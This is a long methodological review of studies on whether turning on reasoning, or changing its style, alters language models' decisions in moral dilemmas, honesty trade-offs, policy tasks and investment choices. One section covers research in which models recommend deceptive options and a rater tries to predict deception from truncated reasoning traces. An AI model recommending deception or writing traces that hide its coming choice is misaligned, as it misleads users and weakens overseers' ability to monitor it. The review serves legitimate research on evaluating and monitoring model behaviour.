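Madur wrote 100 scenarios for the five-model test. They are 15 trolley-style problems, 25 cases about values such as loyalty and fairness, 10 pairs that each describe one case in two wordings, 10 sets of three that vary a personal detail such as nationality or age, and 10 contemporary dilemmas, such as editing the genes of embryos. No panel of ethicists checked the scenarios, but the analysis measures only agreement between answers, which doesn't require a correct verdict.

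Each model answered every scenario three times in each mode. Each time, it returned a verdict, a two-way judgment, a confidence rating, an ethical framework chosen from six labels, a short explanation and a general principle. The explanation came after the verdict, so the answers with reasoning off still count as direct answers. Madur compared the majority judgments in the two modes.

| Model | Verdict changed (95% interval) | Framework label changed (95% interval) |
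|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1% (0–3) | 9% (4–15) |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1% (0–3) | 10% (4–16) |
| GPT-5.5 | 6% (2–11) | 11% (5–18) |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 8% (3–14) | 19% (12–27) |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 9% (4–15) | 15% (8–22) |

The two models that reasoned longest changed the most verdicts. But more reasoning didn't always come with more changes, since GPT-5.5 changed six verdicts with 84 reasoning tokens per call and Gemini changed one with 532.

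Some of these changes would have happened without switching reasoning on or off. Within a single mode, a model's three samples disagreed on between 0 and 7 scenarios, depending on the model and mode. If a model gives its more common verdict two times in three on such a scenario, two separate majority votes of three samples would differ 38% of the time, so seven such scenarios would produce about three flips by chance. The eight flips for DeepSeek and nine for Qwen3.5 are well above that, and GPT-5.5's six probably are too. The single flips for Claude and Gemini could easily be noise.

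The 37 calls that Madur excluded for provider errors or malformed JSON are unlikely to change this. They average fewer than four per model and mode, and losing one of a scenario's three samples matters only when the other two disagree. One scenario did drop out of Qwen3.5's comparison. If the missing calls were mostly answers given with reasoning on in contested scenarios, one or two flips could have gone uncounted, which would matter for a model with only one recorded flip.

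Madur concludes that reasoning changes the framework label more often than it changes the verdict. The label changes are harder to interpret, though, because labels also varied more than verdicts within a single mode, on 4 to 22 scenarios. By the same rough calculation, 22 unstable labels would produce about eight changes by chance, close to the 9 to 11 for Claude, Gemini and GPT-5.5.

The labels may not describe the reasoning. Madur searched the traces for words typical of each framework and checked whether the framework whose words appeared most often matched the model's own label. They matched in at least 90% of cases for Gemini, DeepSeek and Qwen3.5, 58% for GPT-5.5 and 24% for Claude. Claude's figure is very uncertain because only 25 of its traces contained any such words. The labels also didn't shift in a common direction. The share of utilitarian labels rose from 43% to 48% for DeepSeek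 and from 30% to 34% for GPT-5.5, and hardly changed for the other three models.

### Where the verdicts changed

With reasoning off, all five models gave the same majority verdict on 79 scenarios, and at least one differed on the other 21. Those 21 include versions of the footbridge dilemma, torture to find a ticking bomb, harmless taboos, predictive policing and autonomous weapons.

The five models changed 25 verdicts in total, 21 of them on the disputed scenarios. The other four were on the 79 undisputed scenarios, and each left a single model dissenting. The flip rate was therefore about 20% where the models had disagreed and about 1% where they had agreed. Reasoning would thus appear to change decisions rarely on a benchmark of mostly easy cases and often on one made up of hard cases.

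The flips on disputed scenarios tended to bring the models closer together. Five models form ten pairs, and the average number of pairs in agreement rose from 5.4 to 6.7. Agreement rose on 10 scenarios, fell on 4 and stayed the same on 7. The p-value is 0.026, which Madur notes wouldn't be significant after correcting for the roughly 20 comparisons in the study. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, rose from 0.08 to 0.23 on these scenarios, but the interval for the change runs from −0.05 to 0.36. Over all 100 scenarios, alpha rose only from 0.78 to 0.79.

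Part of the convergence may come from how Madur chose the disputed scenarios. They are the ones on which the direct answers disagreed, so some were probably included because of a chance verdict that a second run would have reversed. Agreement on the 79 unanimous scenarios could only fall, because they were chosen for full agreement among the direct answers. A fairer test would use one batch of direct answers to select the disputed scenarios and a new batch to measure agreement on them.

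Reasoning also seemed to make the models treat people more evenly. Of the four three-person sets, the number with inconsistent verdicts fell from three to one for DeepSeek and from two to one for GPT-5.5 and Qwen3.5, and stayed at one for Claude and Gemini. Madur calls enabling reasoning a defensible default where fairness matters, but four sets across five models are thin evidence for that, and the measure doesn't show which person got the harsher verdict. Reasoning slightly reduced consistency on the paired wordings, where Claude and DeepSeek were consistent on all ten pairs without it and on nine with it.

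### Honesty at a price

In *Think Before You Lie*, Yuan, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2026; a Google DeepMind team, not the group that measured rounding errors) found that reasoning shifted models' decisions in one direction. They gave models dilemmas in which being honest means losing something. In one, a manager praises you for an analysis that a teammate wrote, and correcting the mistake means losing a raise of between $1,000 and $100,000. The model recommends either giving the teammate credit or accepting the praise. The researchers wrote one set of these dilemmas and made another by adding such losses to an existing set.

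They tested six open models from the Gemma, Qwen and Olmo families, with 4 to 30 billion parameters. For the direct answer, they read the probabilities of "A" and "B" immediately after the dilemma. For the reasoned answer, they told the model to deliberate, either for 1, 4, 16 or 64 sentences or with no set length. They then asked for a decision and read the same two probabilities.

Without reasoning, the models favored the honest option about 80% of the time, and less often as the downside of honesty grew. With reasoning, they became more likely to recommend honesty, and the effect generally grew with the number of sentences of reasoning. In experiments with people, by contrast, time to deliberate tends to reduce honesty. Gemini 3 Flash, which has a built-in reasoning mode, also became more honest, but its reasoning level made a negligible difference. The effect of length may therefore be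 specific to models that are prompted to reason.

The instruction to deliberate accounts for some of the shift. When the researchers gave that instruction but asked for the answer before the model had written any reasoning, the recommendation had often already changed to the honest one. Researchers who compare only direct answers with answers given after reasoning would attribute this effect to the reasoning text. They can separate the two effects by adding a third condition, in which the model receives the instruction but answers without writing any reasoning.

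### Whether the arguments explain the shift

Yuan and colleagues doubt that the effect comes entirely from the model writing down good arguments for honesty and then following them, because the traces didn't reliably reveal the decision. They took traces from Gemma 27B, half ending in an honest recommendation and half in a deceptive one, and cut each just before it revealed the choice. They then asked Gemini 3 Flash to predict the ending. It was right for about 97% of the honest traces and 53% of the deceptive ones, even though it had read an average of nearly 1,000 words per trace.

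The traces reveal more than the researchers suggest when they describe the second figure as no better than chance. On 100 honest and 100 deceptive traces, these rates mean the rater predicted "honest" 144 times and "deceptive" 56 times. A rater that guessed in those proportions without reading the traces would identify only 28% of the deceptive ones. When this rater predicted deception, it was right 53 times out of 56. Many deceptive traces look balanced or honest, but about half contain clear signs of the coming deception.

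The result was also weaker in other tests. The traces from Qwen and Olmo had no clean place to cut, so the researchers gave the rater the first 1,000 words, which sometimes included the decision. Accuracy on deceptive endings was then 81% for Qwen 30B, 73% for Olmo 7B and 70% for Gemma 27B, compared with 93% to 99% on honest ones.

Where the trace is cut also matters. In one printed example, a babysitter has secretly given meat to the child of vegetarian parents and must explain the wrapper. The trace lists points for and against each option, including that lying could protect the child from punishment and save the babysitter's job. The cut comes just as the model starts to weigh these points. The model treats those two as decisive only after the cut, so the rater never saw its comparison of the reasons.

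Yuan and colleagues propose that deceptive answers are less stable than honest ones because honesty occupies a large region of the model's internal states, while deception occupies small, scattered regions. On this account, writing any long text shifts the model's internal state, which is more likely to leave a deceptive region than an honest one. As evidence, they found that rewording the dilemmas, sampling new traces and adding random noise to the model's internal activations each reversed deceptive answers more often than honest ones.

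A model that usually recommends honesty would show some of that asymmetry even without any special geometry. Suppose it recommends honesty in 80% of runs on every dilemma. A new run would then reverse an honest first answer 20% of the time and a deceptive one 80% of the time. The rate varies across real dilemmas, which would shrink the gap but not remove it.

A further test depends less on that base rate. The researchers took the internal states at the end of two traces with the same recommendation, moved step by step from one state to the other, and checked whether the model would still choose that option along the way. For Gemma 12B, the option stayed above 50% probability on all 192 paths between honest traces but on only 161 of 192 paths between deceptive ones. For Qwen 4B, it stayed above 50% on every path of both kinds. Even with the strongest noise added, it did so on 172 honest paths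 and 164 deceptive ones, a difference that could be due to chance. The stability account therefore has good support in Gemma 12B but little in Qwen 4B.

Instruction training may be a simpler explanation. All the models had received it, and it probably rewards honest advice. A longer answer gives that training more opportunity to affect the recommendation. Yuan and colleagues ask whether such training makes deceptive states fragile, but they didn't test versions without it. They also measured what models recommend to someone else, which may differ from what a model would do when it could gain from lying.

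### Policies the model has and hasn't seen

Han and colleagues tested a business assistant on items that each have a correct action, so their results show more clearly when reasoning helps. On 2,800 items from the kind of policies used in its training, the model was right 93.46% of the time when it reasoned and wrote a JSON object, and 94.14% of the time when it immediately gave a single token. With reasoning, the median output was 542 tokens and the median response time was 8.89 seconds, compared with 1 token and 85 milliseconds without it.

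Even with similar accuracy, the two versions could disagree on up to 12.4% of items if their errors fell on different ones. When the researchers restarted the same model and reran it, its action changed on 3.00% of items with reasoning and JSON, and on 0.29% without them. The format differed too, so reasoning may not be the only cause, but a sampling baseline that measured run-to-run changes in direct answers alone would be too low here.

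For unfamiliar policies, the researchers needed correct answers that didn't depend on opinion. They first had two commercial models label items independently, but the labels agreed poorly. So they wrote a program that applies fixed rules to a set of facts, such as whether a required detail is missing or a request is prohibited, and works out the one correct action. Other language models, which weren't given that action, then turned the facts into realistic policies and requests. On the 300 resulting items, reasoning raised accuracy by 17.3 points in the single-token format (interval 12.3 to 23.0). It must therefore have changed the action on at least 17% of items, and probably more, since some changes will have been for the worse.

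This is probably because the model had already learned which action fits a familiar policy but had to work it out for a new one. Han and colleagues tested this by giving the model extra training on the distinctions it found hard. Reasoning then added 11.7 points, compared with 16.6 for a version given the same amount of random training data. This suggests that training can partly replace reasoning.

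That last result is the least secure. The researchers had other models reword the scenarios without changing the facts or correct actions, then repeated every analysis. The gain from reasoning appeared again. The difference between the two trained versions kept its direction but was no longer reliably different from zero, and an apparent advantage of the single-token format in recognizing when to call a tool disappeared. A result that depends on one set of wordings may not hold for another customer's policy.

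### Patients, portfolios and false statistics

In the kidney study, reasoning changed what the models said about the patients more than it changed which patient they chose for the kidney. Hosseini and colleagues asked the seven models to rate Patient B's responsibility on a five-point scale. With reasoning on, the average rating rose by 0.36 for the illness and by 0.56 for missing out on the transplant. The rating for the habit was already close to the maximum and hardly changed.

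Reasoning raised the share of random choices from 81.5% to 88.0%, mainly because of changes in two models. DeepSeek-V4-Pro picked Patient A in 32.8% of direct answers and 1.7% of reasoned ones, and GPT-5.4-mini's rate fell from 58.9% to 46.1%. The other five models picked Patient A at most 5% of the time in both modes, so their rates could hardly fall further. People in the original study chose Patient A 67.6% of the time.

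Hosseini and colleagues conclude that reasoning widens the gap between models' judgments and their choices. The ratings support this better than the choices, because one model accounts for most of the change in choices. The conversation format also mattered more than reasoning. In the main test, the researchers put many scenarios into one long conversation. When they asked each question separately, random choices fell from 83% to 64% across all the models and modes.

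The researchers also read traces in which a model had rated the patient highly responsible and still chose at random. In 97% of these 279 cases, the model acknowledged the patient's responsibility and then appealed to fairness. At least one model, Claude Haiku 4.5, didn't need to write such an argument to reach this choice, because it also chose at random in every direct answer about kidneys, where it wrote no argument first.

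Reasoning can also strengthen a bias that has nothing to do with the merits. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, asked models to choose between two investment portfolios, A and B, with stated expected returns and risks. They described the choices with the equation

$$\log \frac{P(A)}{P(B)} = \alpha + \kappa\,(\Delta\mu - \beta\,\Delta R).$$

Here $\Delta\mu$ is how much higher A's expected return is than the other option's, and $\Delta R$ is the difference in a measure of risk (the variance plus the squared expected return). $\beta$ is the model's aversion to risk, and $\kappa$ is how strongly its choices respond to the merits. $\alpha$ is the advantage that option A gets from its label and from coming first, and it would be zero if the model judged only on the merits.

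Buchanan and Foster ran four small open models with and without an instruction to explain their reasoning first. The table shows their estimates of $\alpha$, converted into the chance of picking A when the two portfolios are equally good.

| Model | Picks A, direct | Picks A, with reasoning | Risk aversion, direct | Risk aversion, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 54% | 93% | 0.0091 | 0.0050 |
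| Ministral 3 8B | 59% | 82% | 0.0114 | 0.0065 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 67% | 89% | 0.0079 | 0.0097 |
| Qwen3 8B | 58% | 24% | 0.0031 | 0.0039 |

The bias towards A grew in three models and became a bias towards B in Qwen3. Part of the growth could be an artifact, because once a model has stated a choice in its trace, the final answer is almost certain, which makes every effect in the equation look larger, including that of expected return. Dividing $\alpha$ by $\kappa$ corrects for this. The ratio still rises from 4.5 to 14.4 for Llama, from 3.9 to 6.4 for Ministral and from 2.9 to 8.2 for Gemma, so position gained influence relative to expected return. The reversal in Qwen3 is less convincing, because a different selection of portfolios reversed its bias even without reasoning.

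Yuan and colleagues found the opposite in their honesty dilemmas, where models leaned towards the option listed last and longer reasoning reduced this bias. The two studies used different models and questions, and it isn't clear which difference explains the opposite results. In either case, if a study always lists the options in the same order, a change in position bias could look like a change in preference. Researchers can avoid this by running every item in both orders.

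Reasoning had no consistent effect on risk aversion, which fell by a little under half in two models and rose by about a quarter in the other two.

Sometimes a model identifies a problem while reasoning, but its decision doesn't reflect it. In *Trust, but Don't Verify*, Pradhan and Goley (2026) showed models a workplace chat in which four sources disagreed about a figure such as customer retention. One source claimed an impossibly precise margin of ±0.03 percentage points from a sample of 2,400. The models nearly always spotted the flaw when they reviewed that claim alone, but they gave the false statistics almost as much weight as valid ones when combining the four sources into one estimate. Pradhan and Goley report that this happened with reasoning on and off.

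The traces suggest why reasoning didn't help. On the retention question, Claude Sonnet 4.5 questioned the impossible figure in 29% of its traces but still endorsed the source in 48% of those. Claude Opus 4.5 questioned the figure in 15% of its traces and still endorsed the source in 65% of those.

### Which decisions move, and in which direction

Close decisions are the most open to change. Buchanan and Foster found this for position bias when models answered directly. When one portfolio was better on both return and risk, swapping the order never changed which portfolio a model chose. Models chose the same position after a swap, and so switched portfolios, in 14% of cases when higher return came with higher risk and in 42% when the two portfolios were about equally good. Madur's flips followed a similar pattern across moral scenarios. In the kidney study, too, the two models whose choices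 shifted most were the ones whose choices had been divided.

Random sampling also affects close decisions most, so three samples per mode, as in Madur's study, can only identify cases where reasoning may have changed the verdict. Running those cases 50 or 100 times in each mode would show whether reasoning changed the probability of each verdict.

In several of these studies, reasoning moved divided cases towards the answer that the models already gave most often: honesty in the dilemmas, a random draw for the kidney, and the majority verdict in some of the moral scenarios. But on Han and colleagues' unfamiliar policies, reasoning moved the model towards the correct action, whichever of the seven it was, and risk aversion moved in both directions. For questions with no correct answer, it is therefore a reasonable guess that reasoning will strengthen the usual answer, though it doesn't always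 do so.

Which answers change with reasoning also depends on the model. Yuan and colleagues listed the dilemmas on which each model answered deceptively without reasoning but honestly with it. Of the dilemmas on either of two models' lists, an average of only 17% were on both. If two models each changed their answer on 20 dilemmas, that would mean about six in common. A lender who tested which loan applications one model decides differently with reasoning would have to repeat the test after switching to another model.

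## Whether the style of reasoning moves the decision

Turning reasoning on changes some decisions, mostly close ones, and the style of reasoning might matter too. A model can discuss the same loan application in terms of rules or consequences, warmly or coldly, in two lines or two pages. If the style affects who gets the loan, a lender could change its approvals just by editing the tone of a prompt.

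Some researchers recorded the reasoning style that models happened to use. Others assigned a style and looked at the decisions. Assigning a style is a stronger test, although the instruction to use it often changed other things too.

### Style that researchers only observed

*Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?* (Samway, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2025) tested models on a version of the trolley problem in which a self-driving car has lost its brakes and can spare only one of two groups. The 640 versions of the problem varied the size of the groups and the people's age, gender, social status and fitness. Models either reasoned step by step and then chose whom to save, or chose first and explained afterwards. A judge model sorted their reasons into 16 types, of which eight are consequentialist, appealing to outcomes such as the number of lives saved, and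 eight are deontological, appealing to duties or rights, such as treating everyone equally.

| Average over all models | Explanation after the choice | Reasoning before the choice |
|---|---|---|
| Consequentialist share of reasons | 61.5% | 52.6% |
| Preference for the larger group (0 to 1) | 0.641 | 0.792 |

The difference in language was highly significant in a t-test. The researchers say that chains of thought tend to favor deontological reasons, but by these averages a slight majority of the reasons were consequentialist.

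When models reasoned before choosing, they wrote less about outcomes but chose to save more people. This may be partly because "everyone's life counts equally" is classed as a deontological reason in this scheme, even though it also supports saving five people over one. Models that gave this reason more often also tended to save the larger group more often.

All six reasoning models saved the larger group more often than their closest ordinary counterparts did, and five of them used more consequentialist reasons. Saving more lives therefore went with more consequentialist language in this comparison but less in the previous one. Samway and colleagues assigned the order of reasoning and choice, so the rise from 0.641 to 0.792 is evidence that reasoning first changes decisions. They didn't control which ethical language the models used, and they acknowledge that they can't establish what effect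 it had.

Kasat, Singh and colleagues (2026) found in *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* that the language of models' answers hardly varied. They gave 13 models six classic dilemmas, including whether a man may steal a drug to save his dying wife. Each model answered three times under each of three prompts: a plain question, a request to reason step by step, and a request to answer as a moral philosopher. A judge model placed the answers on Lawrence Kohlberg's six-stage scale of moral development, which runs from avoiding punishment to following universal principles. About 86% of the answers fell in stages 5 and 6, compared with roughly 20% for people.

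A style of reasoning that stays the same can't explain why choices differ. Some models, such as Llama 4 Scout, gave arguments from stage 5 or 6 of Kohlberg's scale for actions that the researchers considered more typical of stages 3 and 4. Kasat and colleagues call this "moral decoupling". The evidence is weak, because the stages classify reasons, not actions, and a person at any stage can defend either stealing the drug or leaving it. The researchers also didn't check the judge's labels against human ones. Madur's results give some independent support for a loose link between reasoning style and decision, since the ethical labels in that study changed more often than the verdicts.

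Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?*, compared whole traces. Eight models, two of them variants with thinking turned off, answered 200 factual questions after seeing a document containing a false answer. One prompt presented the document as a new source, and another told the model to rely on its own knowledge. In 71 cases, a model accepted the false answer under one prompt and rejected it under the other.

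Pairs of traces that ended in opposite answers had an average similarity of 0.784, on a measure where 1 means identical. Pairs that ended in the same answer averaged 0.817, and pairs about unrelated questions averaged 0.140. Traces for opposite answers were 96% as similar as traces for the same answer, though the small gap is unlikely to be due to chance (Mann–Whitney test, p = 0.010). In one pair, Claude Sonnet 4.6 recalled in both traces that Tsutomu Seki was an astronomer who had discovered a comet and taught guitar. In one trace it then partly accepted the document's claim that Seki was a politician, and in the other it rejected the claim.

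The method probably makes the traces look more alike than they are. Before comparing them, Jeripity Venkata deleted phrases such as "the document says" and "based on my knowledge", which indicate the source the model relied on. The similarity measure also responds strongly to topic, so "Seki is a politician" and "Seki is not a politician" would score as similar. The result suggests that the facts a model states don't determine its answer, but a few other words in the trace still might. GPT-4o was the one clear exception. Its traces were 0.132 less similar when the answer flipped (95% interval 0.077 to 0.188), though this is based on only 12 pairs.

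### Why these correlations can't show a cause

Suppose a model writes 100 traces about one loan application, half in a cautious tone and half in an upbeat one. It denies the loan after 40 of the 50 cautious traces and 10 of the 50 upbeat ones. These results fit two explanations equally well. The cautious tone may have led the model to focus on risks and deny the loan, or a few early words may have tipped the model towards denial, and it then wrote in a tone to match. Telling the model to write cautiously should raise denials from 50% to 80% if the tone is the cause, but leave them at 50% if the tone only follows the model's leaning.

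When a study covers many different cases, the case can produce both the style of reasoning and the decision. For example, a choice between saving one person and saving five makes a model more likely both to talk about numbers and to save the five.

*The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026) used a model to label 9,831 reasoning traces for self-checking, such as reconsidering a first impression. Verdicts agreed across the study's three prompts only 37.9% of the time on dilemmas where models checked themselves under all three, compared with 76.2% where they never did. Hard dilemmas probably caused both the self-checking and the disagreement, because when one model checked itself on a dilemma, the others did so 85.2% of the time.

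### Assigning an ethical framework

DiSorbo, Ju and Aral (2026), in *Teaching AI to Handle Exceptions*, tested whether models would bend a rule when following it seems unreasonable. They wrote ten scenarios with six levels of violation each, for a total of 60 yes-or-no cases. In one case, a friend asks you to spend no more than $10 on flour for a birthday cake, and the cheapest flour costs $10.01. Of the people who saw this case, 92.3% would buy the flour.

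The researchers then added a sentence telling the model to use a consequentialist, deontological or virtue ethics framework. Virtue ethics judges an act by the character it expresses. They ran GPT-4o 250 times on each combination of case and framework, and Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Haiku 3.5 and Llama 4 Scout 25 times each. In the printed examples, GPT-4o refused to buy the flour under all three frameworks. Its reasons were, respectively, that the friend might be upset, that following the instruction was a duty, and that keeping to the budget showed integrity.

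With the virtue ethics prompt, the models' refusal rates still differed from people's in nearly every case, according to two-sample proportion tests. The exceptions were eight cases for Gemini and two for GPT-4o. DiSorbo and colleagues conclude that prompting with ethical frameworks fails.

Giving models an ethical framework doesn't make them decide as people do, but it may still change their decisions. If a model refused 95% of the time without a framework and 80% with one, and people refused 30% of the time, both rates would differ significantly from the human one. Testing whether the framework changes decisions requires comparing the same model with and without it. The paper doesn't report such a test, although it notes that answers were generally more flexible with the virtue ethics prompt.

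DiSorbo and colleagues also took the first word of each answer as the decision, so the framework text came too late to affect the choice, and only the instruction could have changed it.

In a separate test, GPT-4o-mini had to work through moral reasoning steps before deciding. The average gap between its refusal rates and people's fell from 45.3 to 40.6 percentage points. The number of cases with a statistically significant gap also fell, from 60 to 51, but this is weaker evidence of a change. The reasoning condition had only 10 runs per case, compared with 1,000 without reasoning, so there was less statistical power to detect a gap.

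### Changing the order and place of the instructions

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva collected 2,939 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. Models could blame the narrator, the other party, everyone or no one, or say that they needed more information. The standard prompt asked for a verdict followed by a one-paragraph explanation. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva compared it with three alternatives:

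- the explanation before the verdict;
- the instructions in the system message, a separate field for general rules, with the verdict still first;
- the post alone with no instructions, after which another model classified the reply.

The table shows how often the verdict on 100 unedited posts differed from the verdict under the standard prompt. The last column shows how often three repeat runs of the standard prompt did not all agree, across the full set of posts.

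| Model | Explanation first | Instructions moved | No instructions | Repeat runs disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 21% | 39% | 47% | 3.9% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 13% | 11% | 53% | 6.2% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 27% | 19% | 51% | 13.4% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 30% | 21% | 69% | 9.8% |
| All four | 22.8% | 22.5% | 55.0% | 8.3% |

Asking for the explanation first flipped far more verdicts than repeating the same prompt did, but the comparison isn't quite fair because the repeat runs used the full set of posts and the explanation-first test used only 100. More than half of the verdicts on the full set blamed only the other party, which was the most stable verdict. The 100 posts were split equally among four verdicts, so a larger share of them had unstable verdicts, and repeat runs would probably have disagreed more often on them.

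Moving the instructions is a better baseline because it used the same posts and added no reasoning before the verdict. It flipped almost exactly as many verdicts as putting the explanation first, and it shifted the overall verdicts more. Across the full test of 1,200 original and edited posts, models blamed one side alone in 71.0% of verdicts with the standard prompt, 67.2% with the explanation first and 78.8% with the instructions moved. Reasoning before the verdict may have made the models slightly more even-handed, but moving the instructions, an apparently trivial change in format, had about twice the effect in the opposite direction.

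Removing the instructions seems to have had the largest effect, but the classifier may account for part of that effect. On 59 replies, the classifier agreed with one human annotator 47.5% of the time and with the other 55.9%, while the two annotators agreed with each other 67.8% of the time. The fall in blame is more certain. Models blamed only the narrator in 38.2% of verdicts with the standard prompt and in 9.2% with no instructions. About 21% of the replies without instructions contained no verdict, according to the classifier, but even if all of those had blamed the narrator, the share would have risen only to about 30%.

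The researchers also gave the 1,200 posts to four reasoning models: o3-mini, Claude with extended thinking, DeepSeek R1 and QwQ-32B. Their overall flip rate was 19.4%, ranging from 17.2% for o3-mini to 22.9% for QwQ-32B. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva conclude that explicit reasoning doesn't remove a model's sensitivity to the prompt. The figures support that, but the researchers compare these rates with those of ordinary models, and only repeat runs of the reasoning models would show how many flips were random.

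### Emotions and personalities

Lin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *On Emotion-Sensitive Decision Making of Small Language Model Agents*, tried to induce emotions in models without mentioning them in the prompt. To induce anger, for example, they calculated the difference between a model's internal activations on texts about infuriating events and on texts about other emotional events. They added that difference to the activations while the model made a decision, a technique called activation steering. They tested 23 models with at most 4 billion parameters on about 17,000 scenarios built around seven types of game. In one, the model chooses whether to cooperate with a partner who may betray it.

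Lin and colleagues measured how far each choice moved as a share of the available range. They also steered the models in random directions as a control. Averaging their results over the 23 models gives:

| Steering | Average movement, direct answer | Average movement, with written reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Emotion | 22.5% | 25.6% |
| Random direction | 22.8% | 26.3% |

McNemar's tests, corrected for multiple comparisons, showed significant shifts for many combinations of model, game and emotion. But those tests compared emotional steering with no steering, and random steering moved choices just as far. The researchers note that written reasoning increased the effect of emotion in 18 of 23 models, and suggest that reasoning gives an emotional bias more chance to build up. Their figures show that reasoning also increased the effect of random steering in 19 of 23 models, so it seems to amplify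 disturbances in general.

The emotions had a small effect of their own. With written reasoning, they moved choices by an average of 3.0% of the range in the direction expected from experiments on people, compared with 0.3% for random steering.

It's also unclear how well the steering induced the emotions. Lin and colleagues steered Qwen2.5 models one layer at a time and asked them to name their current emotion. At a strength similar to that in the main experiment, "anger" became the most likely answer in 20 of 88 layers, but "fear", "sadness", "disgust" and "surprise" did so in none. The main experiment steered a third of the layers at once, which may have worked better.

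In *More Than Just Style*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) assigned the Thinking and Feeling personality types from the Myers–Briggs test to four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. They prompted the models to decide by "objective logic and consistency" or by "empathy and personal values". They also trained a Thinking and a Feeling version of each model.

The prompts clearly changed how the models described their preferences. On a 46-item questionnaire, the three models that received prompts chose the Feeling answer at least 87% of the time under the Feeling prompt and at most 9% under the Thinking prompt. Their decisions could change much less. In one task with 4,160 cases, models chose between a machine with one known past payout and a machine with three. Llama 3.2 3B chose the less-tested machine 74.3% of the time with no personality prompt and 78.6% with the Thinking prompt.

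Training had a far larger effect on that task. The Feeling version chose the less-tested machine in 31.3% of cases and the Thinking version in 84.2%. Prompts sometimes had a large effect too. On 1,764 choices between lotteries, the Feeling version of the same model took the riskier option 69.7% of the time, but only 24.4% when it was also given the Thinking prompt. Paired tests with Holm's correction showed differences between the two trained versions at every level of the study, but not on every task or model.

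These results don't measure the effect of a visible style, because the prompts gave the models a rule for deciding and an instruction to apply the personality silently. Liu and colleagues also found that both prompts lowered accuracy on school science questions for all three models, by up to 5.65 percentage points. Adding an instruction can therefore change answers by itself, so an experiment on style needs a neutral instruction of similar length as a control.

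### Arguing the other side, brevity and language

A prompt can also have a model answer, argue against its answer and then decide again. This instruction implies that the first answer may be wrong, which gives the model a reason to switch regardless of how good the argument is. Suppose a model answers 80% of yes-or-no questions correctly and the prompt makes it reverse a random 20% of its answers. Its accuracy falls to 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68%, even though its reasoning is no worse. A fair test would also have the model argue for its first answer, or for a side chosen by a coin toss. If answers change only when the model argues against them, the change comes from which side it was told to argue rather than from debating in general.

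Asking for terse reasoning doesn't favor either option, so it is a cleaner test of style. But it changes both the amount and the style of reasoning, and longer deliberation made models more honest in the study by Yuan and colleagues. Filler text of equal length can help separate the effects of length and style. Reasoning in another language avoids that problem only if the traces contain the same facts and arguments. A model may recall less about a subject in Finnish than in English, so a different decision could come from missing knowledge. If only the language of the trace changed, and the prompt and final answer stayed in one language, translation errors would at least not affect how decisions are classified.

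### Separating a style from a premise

An instruction to reason as a utilitarian specifies what a model should value as well as how it should write, so it can't isolate the effect of style. It favors pushing the man in the footbridge dilemma, however the model words its explanation. "Decide with empathy" has the same problem, because it makes hardship a factor when a model decides on loan applications.

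Researchers can separate the two by varying them independently:

| | Plain style | Warm style |
|---|---|---|
| No added premise | "Explain your decision plainly" | "Explain your decision warmly" |
| Added premise | "Count hardship in the applicant's favor. Explain plainly" | "Count hardship in the applicant's favor. Explain warmly" |

Comparing across a row shows the effect of asking for a style, and comparing down a column shows the effect of the premise. The word "warmly" may still hint at leniency, so each instruction should also be tested with the control suggested for Yuan and colleagues' deliberation prompt, in which the model decides immediately without writing any reasoning.

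Suppose the plain instruction leads to 50% approvals when the model decides immediately and 52% when it reasons first. The warm instruction leads to 58% and 62%. Warmth seems to add 10 points after reasoning, but 8 of those points are there before the model has written anything. The effect of the warm text is

$$(62 - 58) - (52 - 50) = 2 \text{ percentage points}.$$

### A design that isolates style

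An experiment on loan decisions could proceed as follows.

1. Choose styles that carry as little premise as possible, such as formal and informal, and include a neutral instruction.
2. Write at least four wordings of each style instruction. Run every wording on the same applications, in random order and within the same period.
3. Give the model a fixed list of facts to discuss and a target length. Check both afterwards, but don't discard traces that miss the target, because those may be the harder cases.
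4. Remove the final decision from each trace and have people who don't know the instruction identify its style. If they can't, the experiment hasn't tested the style.
5. Classify decisions from the final answer alone, with a parser that has no access to the trace or the instruction.
6. Compare the difference between styles with the difference between wordings of the same style.

For the last step, total variation distance (TV) gives a simple measure:

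$$\text{style effect} = \overline{\mathrm{TV}}_{\text{different styles}} - \overline{\mathrm{TV}}_{\text{same style}}.$$

Each term is an average over pairs of wordings. When each wording has the same number of runs, random sampling inflates both terms by a similar amount, so most of that error cancels.

Suppose five wordings of a cautious style lead a model to approve an application 50%, 54%, 58%, 62% and 66% of the time, an average of 58%, and five wordings of an upbeat style lead to 56%, 60%, 64%, 68% and 72%, an average of 64%. A researcher who tried only one wording of each could find that the upbeat style changes the approval rate by anything from a 10-point fall to a 22-point rise. Two wordings of different styles differ by 8.2 points on average, and two wordings of the same style differ by 8.0, so changing the style as well as the wording adds only 0.2 points to the average difference.

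A permutation test should shuffle the style labels across whole wordings, because shuffling single answers would treat thousands of runs of one wording as independent evidence about the style. The smallest possible p-value then depends on the number of wordings. With three wordings in each of two styles, there are 10 distinct ways to split the six wordings into two groups of three, so the p-value can't fall below 0.1. The minimum is 0.029 with four wordings per style and 0.008 with five.

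### Which shifts exceed the effect of rewording

None of the experiments above compared several wordings of each style, so the best available comparison is with another change that shouldn't matter.

| Change | Shift | Comparison | Larger? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation before verdict | 22.8% of verdicts | Moving the instructions: 22.5% | No |
| No instructions | 55.0% of verdicts | Moving the instructions: 22.5% | Yes, though classifier errors may inflate it |
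| Emotional steering with reasoning, total movement | 25.6% of the range | Random steering: 26.3% | No |
| Emotional steering with reasoning, movement in the expected direction | 3.0% of the range | Random steering: 0.3% | Yes, but small |
| Thinking prompt, choice of machine | 4.3 points | No reworded prompt | Unknown |
| Ethical framework | No figure against the same model without a framework | No reworded prompt | Unknown |

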